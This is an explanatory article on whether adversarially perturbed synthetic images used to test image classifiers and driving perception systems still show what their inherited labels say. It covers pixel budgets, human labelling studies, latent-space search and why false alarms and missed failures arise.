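# Whether adversarially perturbed synthetic data keeps the meaning that tests rely on

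## What must a perturbed test image preserve?

Adversarially perturbed synthetic data is used to test machine perception. A generative model produces images or other sensor readings, and a search program alters them until the system under test gives a different answer. Engineers record a failure when that answer differs from a stored answer they hold to be correct. The method works only if the altered image still shows what the stored answer describes. That depends on how people interpret the image, and most of the search tools do not check it.

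### What perception systems put out, and which data they lack

The simplest perception system is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A self-driving car needs more than a label, so its software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a world model. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), this model is typically a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable thing around the car. The software that plans the car's path works from this list. The list may give another vehicle's speed as too low, leave out a road user, or show a pedestrian as a cyclist. To detect such errors, testers need a reference, which is Hoss and colleagues' term for knowledge of the ideal result.

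Recorded traffic is mostly ordinary driving and contains very little of what testers most want to see. According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), common classes in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Evaluating a vehicle's safety in natural traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. The shortage grows as vehicles become safer, because they get into fewer dangerous situations to learn from. A single misread video frame may do no harm, but several in a row may be dangerous, and such runs are much rarer than single errors.

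Generated data can supply some of what the recordings lack. Waymo (2026) announced a model that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Its cars had by then driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, but the company describes such events as almost impossible to capture at scale in reality. The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder noted, so it is better evidence of what engineers want from generated data than of the data's quality.

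Research on testing mainly uses a few types of generative model. A variational autoencoder uses one network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and another to rebuild an image from such a list. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so it can turn pure noise into an image, often guided by a text prompt. All of these models produce images from a numerical code, and engineers call the space of possible codes the latent space. A small step in that space can change the pose, colour or style of a whole image.

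A generator on its own yields unusual pictures, many of which the system under test may handle well. Adversarial perturbation steers the process towards the ones it gets wrong. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a test generator, a program that produces altered inputs meant to expose failures, and its workings are typical. The program starts from a seed, an image to which the classifier gives the expected label, and makes 25 slightly altered copies of the seed's latent code. It then ranks the resulting images by a score:

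fitness(x) = confidence in the expected label − highest confidence in any other label

The program keeps the ten codes with the lowest scores, recombines and mutates them to fill a new set of 25, and repeats the cycle for up to 250 rounds. A score below zero means the classifier now assigns higher confidence to another label, so the program stops and returns the image as a failure. Both terms of the formula are the classifier's confidence values, so the score does not measure what the image shows.

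Engineers test systems on perturbed images to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with crafted inputs. They also use these tests to estimate how reliably a system will work in ordinary use, though researchers disagree about which kinds of perturbation suit that purpose.

### The label an image inherits

Every software test needs a way to tell right output from wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the test oracle problem. Without an automated oracle, a person has to look at the result and decide, and no one has yet looked at an image that a program has just generated.

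Long before image classifiers became common, software testers had a partial way to check programs without knowing the correct output. For example, they can test a sine function using the rule that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). If the program returns different values for the two, it contains a bug. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), researchers have applied the idea to learned systems by transforming the data in ways they expect to leave the output unchanged or to change it in a known way. For instance, a classifier should still label a slightly altered picture of a 5 as a 5.

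The analogy is imperfect because the rule about sines is a theorem that holds for every number, while the rule about altered pictures is an expectation about human readers and can be false for a particular picture.

Test generators rely on the assumption that small perturbations leave an image's correct label unchanged. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual practice, in which the tool applies small perturbations to a seed whose label the testers know and treats that label as the correct answer for the result. This inherited answer is the expected label, while the true label is the one that competent people give the altered image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption formally as O(x*) = O(x) for every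 altered image x* within distance ε of x. Here O(x) is the label that people give to image x, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under a chosen distance measure. If the assumption holds, the inherited label is right and no one needs to look at x*, but the test can't detect the images for which it fails.

The seed's own label is sometimes an assumption too. When Maryam and colleagues tested with a variational autoencoder, they encoded images from an existing test set with known labels. With the other two designs, they requested an image of a given class and accepted it as a seed if the classifier under test agreed, so the seed's label depended on the system being tested. Such a check can accept an image that nobody can read. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) shows a generated image that people judged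 invalid but the classifier labelled as expected. When the researchers moved its latent code towards the generator's average, the image became readable and the classifier got it wrong.

The search itself may make the assumption fail more than occasionally, because it keeps altering an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a good classifier may not change its answer until the picture's meaning has changed. Riccio and Tonella summarise earlier work in which they found that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the tool was testing a high-quality system than a poor one. Testers should therefore be more wary of an unchecked list of failures when the system is good.

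### Readable, realistic and still the same digit

People in this field use the word "valid" loosely, but Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. By this definition, a clear photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier. Conventional programs often reject invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function raises an error when it receives a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so it will return the name of an animal for the car.

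Label preservation is stricter than validity because it also requires the true label of the altered image to equal the expected label. A valid image may therefore have lost its label. Realism, the degree to which an image looks like real sensor data, is a separate property. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. The image is valid, and if the seed was a dog and people still see a dog, it has also kept its label.

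Their experiments produced the opposite case. They started every digit test from a 5, and one generator turned a 5 from a collection of photographed house numbers into a picture that human assessors read as a 1. The generator was good at making images that looked like real house numbers, but here it had changed the digit. The test therefore recorded an error for any classifier that correctly answered "1".

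The same study's tests on everyday photographs produced a third image, whose seed was a pizza. Its small-scale textures resembled those of real photographs closely enough for it to pass two automatic validators, programs that accept or reject generated inputs before testers use them. The human assessors saw no real-world object in it, and Riccio and Tonella call it "an incoherent patch of disparate elements". No classification of such an image can be correct, so a wrong one is not evidence against the classifier.

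These cases matter because realism is much easier to compute than meaning, and tool builders are tempted to measure realism instead. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a tool for testing systems under combinations of perturbations, states that the tool does not assess semantic validity and uses quality scores as a substitute. For images, the score measures the statistical distance between the perturbed pictures and the unperturbed ones. Near the limit of what people can recognise, some images with worse scores were easier to identify than images with better ones, so a cut-off on such a score would discard usable tests and keep unusable ones.

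How much an image must preserve also depends on the aim of the test. Merabishvili and colleagues distinguish robustness testing, which stresses a system with perturbations that keep the meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for new valid inputs near the system's decision boundaries. In generalisation testing, an image may differ greatly from its seed and still be useful, as long as someone determines the correct answer again. If the tester reuses the seed's label, that label must still be correct for the new image. An odd appearance does not in itself invalidate the test result, but it matters when judging whether the failure would ever occur outside the laboratory.

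### Six outcomes of one test

Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class" to their human oracle's possible answers, for images that nobody can label. People can then judge that the expected label still fits the altered image, that another label fits, or that none does. The system under test, which labelled the seed correctly, either changes its answer or keeps it.

| | True label kept | True label changed | True label absent |
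|---|---|---|---|
| **System's answer changed** | True failure | False alarm | False alarm |
| **System's answer unchanged** | Correct answer | Missed failure | Empty pass |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a seed image of a handwritten 5. A perturbation then thickens one stroke slightly, but people still see a 5. If the classifier outputs 6, the tester has found a true failure, while an output of 5 is correct.

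Suppose the perturbation bends the lower curve of the digit until it closes into a loop, and people read a 6. If the classifier outputs 6, it is correct, but the tool compares that answer with the inherited label of 5 and reports a failure, which is a false alarm. If the classifier outputs 8, it has made a real mistake, but about a 6. The report is still a false alarm because it presents the image as evidence that the classifier misreads 5s. A developer who added the image to the training data under its inherited label would be training the classifier to call a 6 a 5.

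If closing the loop means the image no longer shows a 5 but the classifier still answers 5, the classifier is wrong and the tool counts a pass. Tramèr and colleagues give a real example of such a missed failure with another digit. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and overly rigid classifiers still labeled it 3.

Finally, the perturbation may smear the strokes until no digit remains. The classifier must still choose a digit because it has no label for "no digit". A changed answer is then a false alarm, and an unchanged one is an empty pass, which counts as a success but provides no information. One example of an empty pass is the unreadable image that Merabishvili and colleagues' classifier labelled as expected.

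Under the standard formal definition, as Tramèr and colleagues state it, an altered image is an adversarial example if it lies within the budget ε and the classifier's answer on it differs from its answer on the original. The definition has no condition on what people see in the altered image, so it does not separate the cells of the top row, and it identifies true failures only where the assumption about labels holds. Maryam and colleagues give three examples that a tool counting only misclassifications would include, since all three made digit classifiers fail: a 9 that people still read as a 9, a readable digit that no longer matches its expected label, and a shape that is not a digit.

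The bottom row poses a different problem because testers seldom see such cases. A program like the one Maryam and colleagues built returns an image only after the classifier's answer has flipped. If the answer holds, the program discards the candidate or ends its run without returning an image. Human reviewers can therefore weed out false alarms from the output, but they can't find missed failures there. To find those, someone has to search deliberately for images whose meaning has changed while the classifier's answer has not.

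For the top row, testers can easily correct the failure count once people have inspected the images. Riccio and Tonella, like Maryam and colleagues, calculate label preservation among valid images only, so the number of true failures is roughly the number of reported failures multiplied by the share of images that are valid and by the share of valid images that kept their label. If a tool reports 100 failures, people can read 80 of the images, and half of those 80 still show the original class, the tester has 40 true failures. The share that kept their label can affect the result more than the other factors, as it ranged from 9% to 100% across the tools and datasets in Riccio and Tonella's study.

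## Does an invisible change always leave the meaning intact?

People give the same label to two images they cannot tell apart, so an invisible change leaves the true label intact. However, test generators measure the distance between the two images' pixel values, not whether people can see the change, and they accept any change within the perturbation budget ε. An image within the budget may look different to people, and may even show something else.

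### Three ways to measure a change

A grey image is a list of brightness values, often scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A four-pixel image might have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. One perturbation raises every pixel by 0.1, while another raises only the first pixel, by 0.2. Researchers mostly use three distances to compare such changes. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any pixel.

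| | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four pixels up by 0.1** | 4 | √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **One pixel up by 0.2** | 1 | √(0.2²) = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large by L2, but the single brighter pixel is the smaller change by L0 and the larger by L∞. None of these distances depends on where the changed pixels are. Changing twenty pixels to close the lower curve of a 5 into a loop moves the image exactly as far from the original as changing twenty scattered background pixels by the same amount.

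Colour images usually store red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each value move by eight steps, or about 3% of the range. L2 budgets need a different scale, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) give one in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 values. The greatest possible L2 distance between two such images is about 388, and photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, are typically about 130 apart. Moving every value by the full 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12.

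The limit must apply to the total change from the original image to the finished one, which is easy to get wrong in code. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, checked a published attack that had apparently reduced a defence's accuracy to almost nothing. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake.

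In the broadest sense, Tramèr and colleagues explain, an adversarial example is any image x* made so that the classifier's answer, f(x*), differs from O(x*), the label people give it. A search program can compute f(x*) at every step, but it can't ask people for O(x*) each time. Researchers instead limited the distance between x* and the original image, which a computer can check, and hoped this would keep the meaning constant. They began with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, because the images were so simple.

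### Two kinds of error within one budget

Tramèr and colleagues use the term "sensitivity-based" for the usual kind of adversarial example, in which the classifier changes its answer because of something it should have ignored. In an invariance-based adversarial example, people change their answer and the classifier does not. For an original x that the classifier labels correctly, x* is invariance-based if

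f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ⊥ stands for the garbage class, so people must still be able to name what the altered image shows. Any image that meets this condition is a missed failure.

Whether a budget admits these images depends on how close the nearest image of another class lies. For an original with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

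ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

where Δ is the change added to x. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), no change within the budget can turn x into a picture of something else. It could still turn x into a picture of nothing, because the definition leaves out the garbage class. The value also varies between images, so one budget for a whole test set is safe only if it lies below the smallest ε*(x) in the set. Nobody can determine that value without knowing how people would label the altered images.

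Choosing a very small ε as a precaution would exclude many harmless changes that the system ought to withstand. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same L2 size, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. If ε is below 19, the test never includes that noise, although a classifier that fails on it has a real fault. Raising ε above 19 also admits the pineapple image, which keeps the label "goldfinch", so a classifier that recognises the pineapple fails the test. Any photograph of a small object has this problem, because changing a few pixels can cover the object.

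The underlying problem is that distance does not always match meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images in x's class are closer to x than any image in another class. The goldfinch example shows that L2 is misaligned, and no choice of ε can fix that.

Their Lemma 4 limits how much a better distance can help. It states that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people. With such a distance for handwritten digits, someone could store one labelled image of each digit and classify any new image by copying the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is the nearest, so the label is always right. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance that is 0 if the classifier puts two images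 in the same class and 1 if it does not.

A tester with a perfectly aligned distance would therefore already have the perfect classifier that the developers are trying to build. The lemma covers every measure of similarity, including those a network learns from human judgements, but it rules out only perfect alignment over all possible images. A simple distance may still be reliable for images close to ordinary photographs, and only experiments with people can establish how close they must be.

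### Digits that changed inside a certified budget

Tramèr and colleagues searched for small perturbations that change the class of an MNIST digit. For a given digit, such as an 8, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then picked the closest one. For L0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried applying only some of them, since erasing part of an 8 is enough to make a 3. For L∞, it blended the original towards the other digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

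Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. People had little trouble with the unaltered images, as all evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100.

| How the team made the images | Distance and budget | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
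| 100 automated | L∞, 0.3 | 21% |
| Handmade | L∞, 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 automated | L∞, 0.4 | 37% |
| Handmade | L∞, 0.4 | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person with an editor changed the label more than twice as often as the program did. The automated results therefore underestimate what the budget allows.

Classifiers built to resist perturbations did worse on these images than an undefended one. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training images and teach the classifier to keep giving the original labels. On the images whose label had changed at L∞ 0.3, the undefended classifier agreed with people 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained at that budget never did. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made classifiers more prone to this error.

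Some defences come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy. One digit classifier is proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4, counting the test set's original labels as correct. On the 100 automated images at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, so a test that reuses those labels would have rated it highly. But it agreed with people on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the 50 handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it only covers agreement with the original labels, which people no longer gave to many of the images.

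Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a classifier can score so well on ordinary test data. A simplified version of their model reduces an image to two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and people label the image by its sign alone. The second is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first, because the dataset's creators left out less clear-cut cases. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on this data, and no change of up to 0.99 in either number can alter its answer, yet a change of just over ½ in the first number reverses the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar cue. It is a fairly good sign of an 8 there and survives L∞ changes of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor guide to whether digits in general are 8s.

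Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

### Photographs and stronger classifiers

These results can be criticised for relying on simple images of digits and very large changes, since a budget of 0.4 corresponds to 102/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other vision task then had strongly robust classifiers, and they expected photographs to show the same problem once such classifiers existed. They could cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, though that is still about three times the common budget.

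Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that set a new record for robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. They ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on the 10,000 test images, and the classifier still gave the original label to 73.71% of them. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 perturbed images that the classifier mislabelled. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the same images before the attack, so the perturbation had made many of them harder to recognise.

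Bartoldson and colleagues treated an image as still showing its original class if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, named that class. The other 727 images did not meet this standard, so 28% of the classifier's recorded failures were false alarms. The team calls all 727 invalid, using the word more broadly than Riccio and Tonella do. Many of these images no longer showed anything clear. For 39% of the 727, though, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the classifier, and the team describes these images as clear depictions of another class. Excluding all 727 raises the classifier's accuracy to 79.49%.

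They also estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of the whole attacked test set. This figure assumes that people would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. The panel was also tiny and made up of the researchers themselves. A separate calculation gives the estimate some support. The researchers extrapolated from classifiers of various sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training. One would expect that plateau if about a tenth of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels say.

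Fort reports similar cases for a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network. With the 8/255 limit on pixel changes correctly enforced, an attack made the system mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same wrong answers as the system. This shows that such cases exist, but two pictures and one audience are too few to show how common they are.

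For larger photographs, the effect on people depends on which classifier is used to design the perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and showed each one for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations designed to fool an ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers at L2 budgets up to 30. But when the perturbations were designed to fool an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. Using that network, the researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which people reported 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

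The 90% figure does not apply to the common L∞ budget of 8/255, because an L2 distance of 30 is more than twice what that budget allows on these photographs. But people reported the chosen animal more than 10% of the time once the L2 budget reached about 9, so a budget that is safe for testing an ordinary classifier may be unsafe for testing a robust one. With an ordinary network, the search first finds patterns that change the network's answer but that people ignore, while with a robust network it has to alter features that people also use.

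Robust classifiers may be poor substitutes for human labellers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand L∞ changes of 4/255. They searched the latent space of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently placed in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these pictures, choosing between the two classes. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time, but matched each classifier's answer only about half the time.

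The classifiers' average agreement had to be 50%, because the two classifiers disagree on every picture and exactly one of them matches any given answer. The figure is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems, though it does matter that none of the four did clearly better than its rivals. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So when a robust classifier changes its answer, the picture's meaning may have changed or the classifier may be wrong, and someone has to look at the picture to find out which.

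### Noticing a change, being swayed by it and seeing something else

People may notice a perturbation, it may influence their judgement, and it may change the label they give. These effects can occur separately, and researchers measure them with different tasks.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 people to pick out perturbed images. Before they began, the participants saw an image perturbed at 8/255, the common budget, as an example of a highly perturbed one, so the survey's designers evidently did not consider that budget invisible. People can notice a change and still label the image correctly, however. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified more than 93% of photographs correctly under plainly visible geometric masks.

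Influence is harder to detect, because under normal conditions people's answers depend mostly on the original object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore made the task difficult in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then had to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. The perturbations pushed ten networks towards the wrong class and had an L∞ size of 32/255, which was large enough to notice. For comparison, the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength the same but hardly affected the networks.

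People made more mistakes with the adversarial version. A later analysis of the same experiment estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a moderate standardised effect size of 0.66. In some of Elsayed and colleagues' trials, neither answer was correct, for example when people had to call an aeroplane either a cat or a dog. They still chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance, which loss of image quality alone does not explain.

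That later analysis, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), studied much fainter changes without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, people picked the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to create the images picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was reliable but small, with a standardised size of about 0.2, and it grew as the budget rose to 16/255.

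Some researchers doubt that people and networks respond to the same thing in such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. It fell to nearly chance level once the researchers controlled which images people saw and which answers they could choose from. The paired design used by Veerabadran and colleagues partly answers this objection, because people chose differently from the same two images when the question named a different class. But their result isn't evidence that the label changed, since someone can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still see both as omelettes.

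A test's expected label depends on what people call the altered image when they have time to look at it. Veerabadran and colleagues perturbed photographs of 256 × 256 pixels to fool a set of highly accurate networks, and report that people made relatively few errors in naming them even at 16/255, twice the common budget. They also repeated the cat-and-dog task from the 2018 experiment with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Most of the animals remained recognisable, but in a few photographs the perturbation may have obscured details people needed to tell a cat from a dog.

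## How does perturbing a generator change what its images show?

A pixel budget limits both how far an image may change and which faults a test can find. Dunn, Kroening and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to older test methods in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier may fail on an object with an unusual shape, position, texture or colour, and small pixel changes to existing photographs rarely produce such an object. Their method uses a generator to vary these features, and they report that it found faults that existing methods missed, including some they had planted. But without a pixel budget, a tester needs another reason to trust the inherited label.

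### Three places to make the change

Testers can perturb generated data in the finished image, inside the generator, or in the data that trains the generator.

A finished synthetic image can be attacked in the same ways as a photograph. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 each on their mostly synthetic training images. Because this method also limits changes with a pixel budget, it has the same budget problems as an attack on a photograph.

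Inside the generator, the program can change the latent code that produces the image or interfere with a diffusion model as it removes noise. According to *Deceptive Diffusion* (Beerens, Higham and Higham, 2024), AdvDiffuser adds an adversarial perturbation at every denoising step. The remaining steps process the perturbation along with the rest of the image, so it can become part of the scene instead of a layer of noise on top. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) leave the original denoising network unchanged, attach a trainable copy of some of its layers, and adjust the copy until the classifier mislabels the resulting image.

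Beerens and colleagues took the third route and changed the training data. Their attacks on the 60,000 MNIST training digits fooled their classifier 86.5% of the time. They trained a diffusion model on the images that fooled it, keeping the original labels. This model produces new adversarial images on request, without any search. When they requested 100 images of each digit, the classifier's prediction differed from the requested digit 93.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for images from a model trained on clean digits.

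Beerens and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of clean and attacked images. The classifier's accuracy on the generated digits fell roughly in proportion to the attacked share of the training data. Someone who slipped attacked images into a shared dataset could therefore affect a generator that other people unknowingly trained on it. Beerens and colleagues call the generated images convincing, but they report no human labelling of them. The 93.6% is the share of images that the classifier labelled as something other than the requested digit, so it may include images that no longer show that digit.

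### The latent search, step by step

Most test generators of this kind search the latent space. Maryam and colleagues built a program that runs the same search on variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models.

From the seed's latent code z, it makes 25 altered copies by mutation:

new z = z + noise × step

The noise is a list of random numbers, one for each number in z, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator turns each copy into an image, and the program calculates the image's fitness score, which is the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the expected label is 5 and the classifier gives 0.70 to 5 and 0.20 to 6, the score is 0.50. If those confidences change to 0.45 and 0.48, the score is −0.03 and the classifier now labels the image 6.

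The ten codes with the lowest scores survive. The program replaces the other fifteen by crossover. It repeatedly picks two survivors at random, cuts both codes at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then mutates each new code with the formula above.

Because the survivors stay in the population, the best score should never get worse, but it can stall. If the score has not changed since the previous round, the program doubles the step, so ten stalled rounds in a row would multiply the step by 1,024. Once the score improves, the program returns to the initial step. The search ends at the first misclassification.

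Maryam and colleagues tried two initial step sizes, one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of values they had observed in each generator's codes. With the autoencoder for handwritten digits, the smaller step led to a misclassification for only 4 of 99 seeds, and the larger step for all 99. Testers with limited computing time therefore have good reason to prefer large steps.

### Why a small step can change the subject

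In the same study, the GAN for handwritten digits produces 784 pixels from a code of 100 numbers, and the one for ImageNet produces more than 150,000 pixel values from 128 numbers and a class label. Each number in the code therefore affects many pixels. A small change to one number can bend a stroke in a digit, brightening some pixels and darkening others in a coordinated way, whereas random noise added to pixels mostly looks like grain.

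For a very small change, the effect on the image is approximately

change in image ≈ J × change in code

where J is a table that lists how strongly each pixel responds to each number in the code. These responses vary from place to place in the latent space. Consider an autoencoder trained on all ten digits. Most of its codes should produce clear digits, so the codes for shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9 have to fit into a fairly narrow region. A short step across that region can close the top of the 4, while a step of the same length elsewhere might only slant the digit a little.

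Step sizes are also hard to compare between generators, because the same step moves a longer code farther. Adding noise to a code of d numbers moves it by about √d times the step size, which is 10 times for a 100-number code and 128 times for the diffusion models' 16,384-number code. This is one reason to set the step separately for each generator, as Maryam and colleagues did.

Some parts of a generator are safer to perturb than others. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) describes attacks on StyleGAN, a type of GAN with a style code for the overall look of the image and separate noise inputs for fine detail. The researchers made 2,400 adversarial images by perturbing the style code and another 2,400 by perturbing the noise inputs, covering ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. They showed every image to three online workers, and the majority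 answer matched the expected label for 99.2% of the images. Changing the noise inputs kept images close to the originals, while changing the style code had coarser effects and in a few cases made the image unrecognisable or led workers to choose another label. Latent perturbation can therefore preserve an image's meaning, but the classes here were broad, and it is probably harder to turn one kind of scene into another than a 4 into a 9.

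### A search that stops when the answer changes

The search stops when the classifier's answer changes. A change in an image's true class should change that answer, so the search is more likely than random sampling to return images that no longer match their original label, even if very few latent steps change what an image shows.

An invented example with a single latent number z shows how this happens. At z = 0 the image is a 5, and as z increases, the lower curve of the 5 gradually closes. People see a 6 once z passes 1.95. The classifier switches from 5 to 6 at 1.85, so it is wrong between 1.85 and 1.95. The search starts at 0, increases z by a fixed step and stops at the first image that the classifier calls a 6.

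| Classifier switches at | Step | Search stops at | People see | Reported failure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5 | a true failure |
| 1.85 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 | a false alarm |
| 1.93 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 6 | a false alarm |

With steps of 0.1, the search lands inside the range where the classifier is wrong. Steps of 0.5 skip that range by going from 1.5 straight to 2.0, where the classifier's answer of 6 is correct. In the last row, developers have improved the classifier so that it is wrong only between 1.93 and 1.95, and steps of 0.1 now skip the range too. With this step, the tool reports one failure both before and after the improvement, but the first is real and the second is a false alarm.

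If the starting point varies at random, the chance of landing in the range where the classifier is wrong is the width of that range divided by the step size, capped at 100%. For the original classifier, the chance is 100% with steps of 0.1 and 20% with steps of 0.5. For the improved classifier, whose range is only 0.02 wide, the chance is already down to 20% with steps of 0.1, so four in five reported failures would be false alarms. False alarms can therefore make up a growing share of the reports as the system improves.

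A classifier that switches from 5 to 6 exactly where people do would produce only false alarms. One that switches too late, say at 2.05, would still produce false alarms, and the search would also miss a real mistake. At 2.0 people see a 6 and the classifier still answers 5, but the program counts this as a pass and moves on to 2.1.

The example assumes that the classifier and people switch at nearly the same point, but real classifiers may differ more from people. Gaziv and colleagues found that a perturbation had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as it changed those of an adversarially trained network. On the scale of the example, that network would switch at about 1, and short steps would usually stop while people still saw a 5. More robustness also did not always increase the effect on people. Among networks trained to withstand L2 changes of 1, 3 and 10,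 the one trained at 3 produced the perturbations that disrupted people's answers most at a given budget.

A real latent space also has many directions, and the search may find one in which the classifier's answer changes long before the image's meaning does. A classifier that is accurate overall can therefore still produce true failures. Whether false alarms increase after an improvement depends on which mistakes the developers fixed. The example also assumes everyone draws the same sharp boundary between 5 and 6, but people disagree about borderline shapes, and some shapes in between may not look like any digit.

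The real program tries 25 random changes per round and sometimes doubles their size, rather than moving in equal steps along a line. If several images fool the classifier in the same round, the program returns the one with the lowest score, usually the one the classifier most confidently places in another class. If the classifier is good, that image is more likely than the others to have really changed class.

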